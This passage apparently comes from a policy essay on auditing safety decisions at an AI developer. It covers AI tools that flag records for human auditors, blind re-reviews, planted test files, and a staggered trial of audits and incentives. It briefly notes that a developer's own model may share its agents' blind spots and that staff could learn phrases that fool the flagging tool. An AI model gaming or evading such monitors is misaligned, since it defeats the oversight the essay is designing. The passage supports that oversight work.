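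AI might be more useful for choosing which decisions people should examine. Suppose it reads the records of all 1,000 decisions and flags 80% of the 20 unsafe ones and 10% of the sound ones. Examining the 114 flagged records would take 2.6 auditors. If they noticed half of the unsafe decisions in those records, they would catch eight, twice as many as nine auditors would catch by examining records at random. With a worse tool that flags 40% of unsafe decisions and 30% of sound ones, it would take almost seven auditors to examine the 302 flagged records, and they would catch four unsafe decisions.

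The tool's accuracy would depend heavily on what staff write down. It could easily check whether a required test left any logs, or whether someone approved 500 transcripts two minutes after opening them. It would have more trouble judging whether a plausible explanation for a strange alert was right. The NRC used AI tools to look for overlaps between its inspection procedures, which is closer to the easier checks, and its staff then drew up the proposals.

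Choosing whose AI to use is also difficult. A developer would naturally use its own model, but that model might share the blind spots of the agents whose behaviour the staff were meant to judge. A rival's model would avoid some of this problem but would need access to the developer's secrets. Staff could also learn which phrases get a favourable result from the tool. The company should therefore also have people examine a random sample of unflagged files without the tool's help.

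### A trial inside one developer

Most of the numbers in these calculations are invented, but a developer could replace many of them with measurements in a year or two.

A combined scheme would begin by recording decisions, because auditors need a list of them to choose a random sample or calculate an audit rate. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record that covers five things: who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand and what they said, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. Staff should write most of this before they act. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. This seems right, since if no decision ever changes, either the company's decisions are exceptionally good or it is ignoring the challenges.

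Next, a separate group would re-review a random tenth of every team's decisions without knowing how they had turned out. The group would report any danger that remained, but nobody would lose pay because of its findings. Re-reviewing every team at the same rate would let the company compare their results fairly. If it used the ordinary audits instead, a team with more audits would appear to make more mistakes because more of its decisions were checked.

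The company would also plant invented files to measure *d*. If the true value were 50%, an estimate from 40 files would usually be within about 15 points. That is quite imprecise, because audits alone would require an audit rate of 57% if *d* is 35%, and 31% if *d* is 65%. With 100 files, the margin shrinks to about ten points, but auditing them at five days each would take more than two auditor-years. The company could save some effort by giving several auditors the same file. It could test an AI reviewer on thousands of files for much less, as long as none of the files were in the model's training data.

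Then the company would introduce the changes at different times. With eight teams, for instance, all eight might spend the first three months with only records and re-reviews. Four teams chosen at random would then get more frequent audits, while the other four got the forfeiture rule and protected reporting. Six months later, each group would also get what the other had. Comparing teams at the same date would control for anything that affected the whole company, such as a rushed launch, and giving the two groups the changes in a different order would help separate the effect of audits from that of incentives. The results would be suggestive at best unless several developers ran the same trial, because eight teams is a small sample and people talk to each other and change jobs.

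To test the scheme, the company would have to choose what to count. Suppose the scheme halves the share of unsafe decisions from 2% to 1%, and re-reviewers notice half of the unsafe ones. Detecting that drop would take about 4,700 re-reviewed decisions in each group, or more than nine years of all the company's decisions. A more common lapse is much easier to study. If 20% of closed alerts have no written reason and the scheme reduces that to 10%, about 200 alerts in each group could be enough, or somewhat more because decisions from the same team tend to be alike. Better paperwork might not mean better judgement, so re-reviewers should also grade a smaller number of decisions in depth.

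To test whether incentives can replace audits, the company would still have to remove some audits. Once every team had both, it could lower the audit rate in a few teams at a time, again in random order, while the re-reviews continued at the same rate. It should keep examining the riskiest decisions throughout. If lapses rose in the teams with fewer audits, it would restore the old rate there and leave the other teams' rates unchanged.
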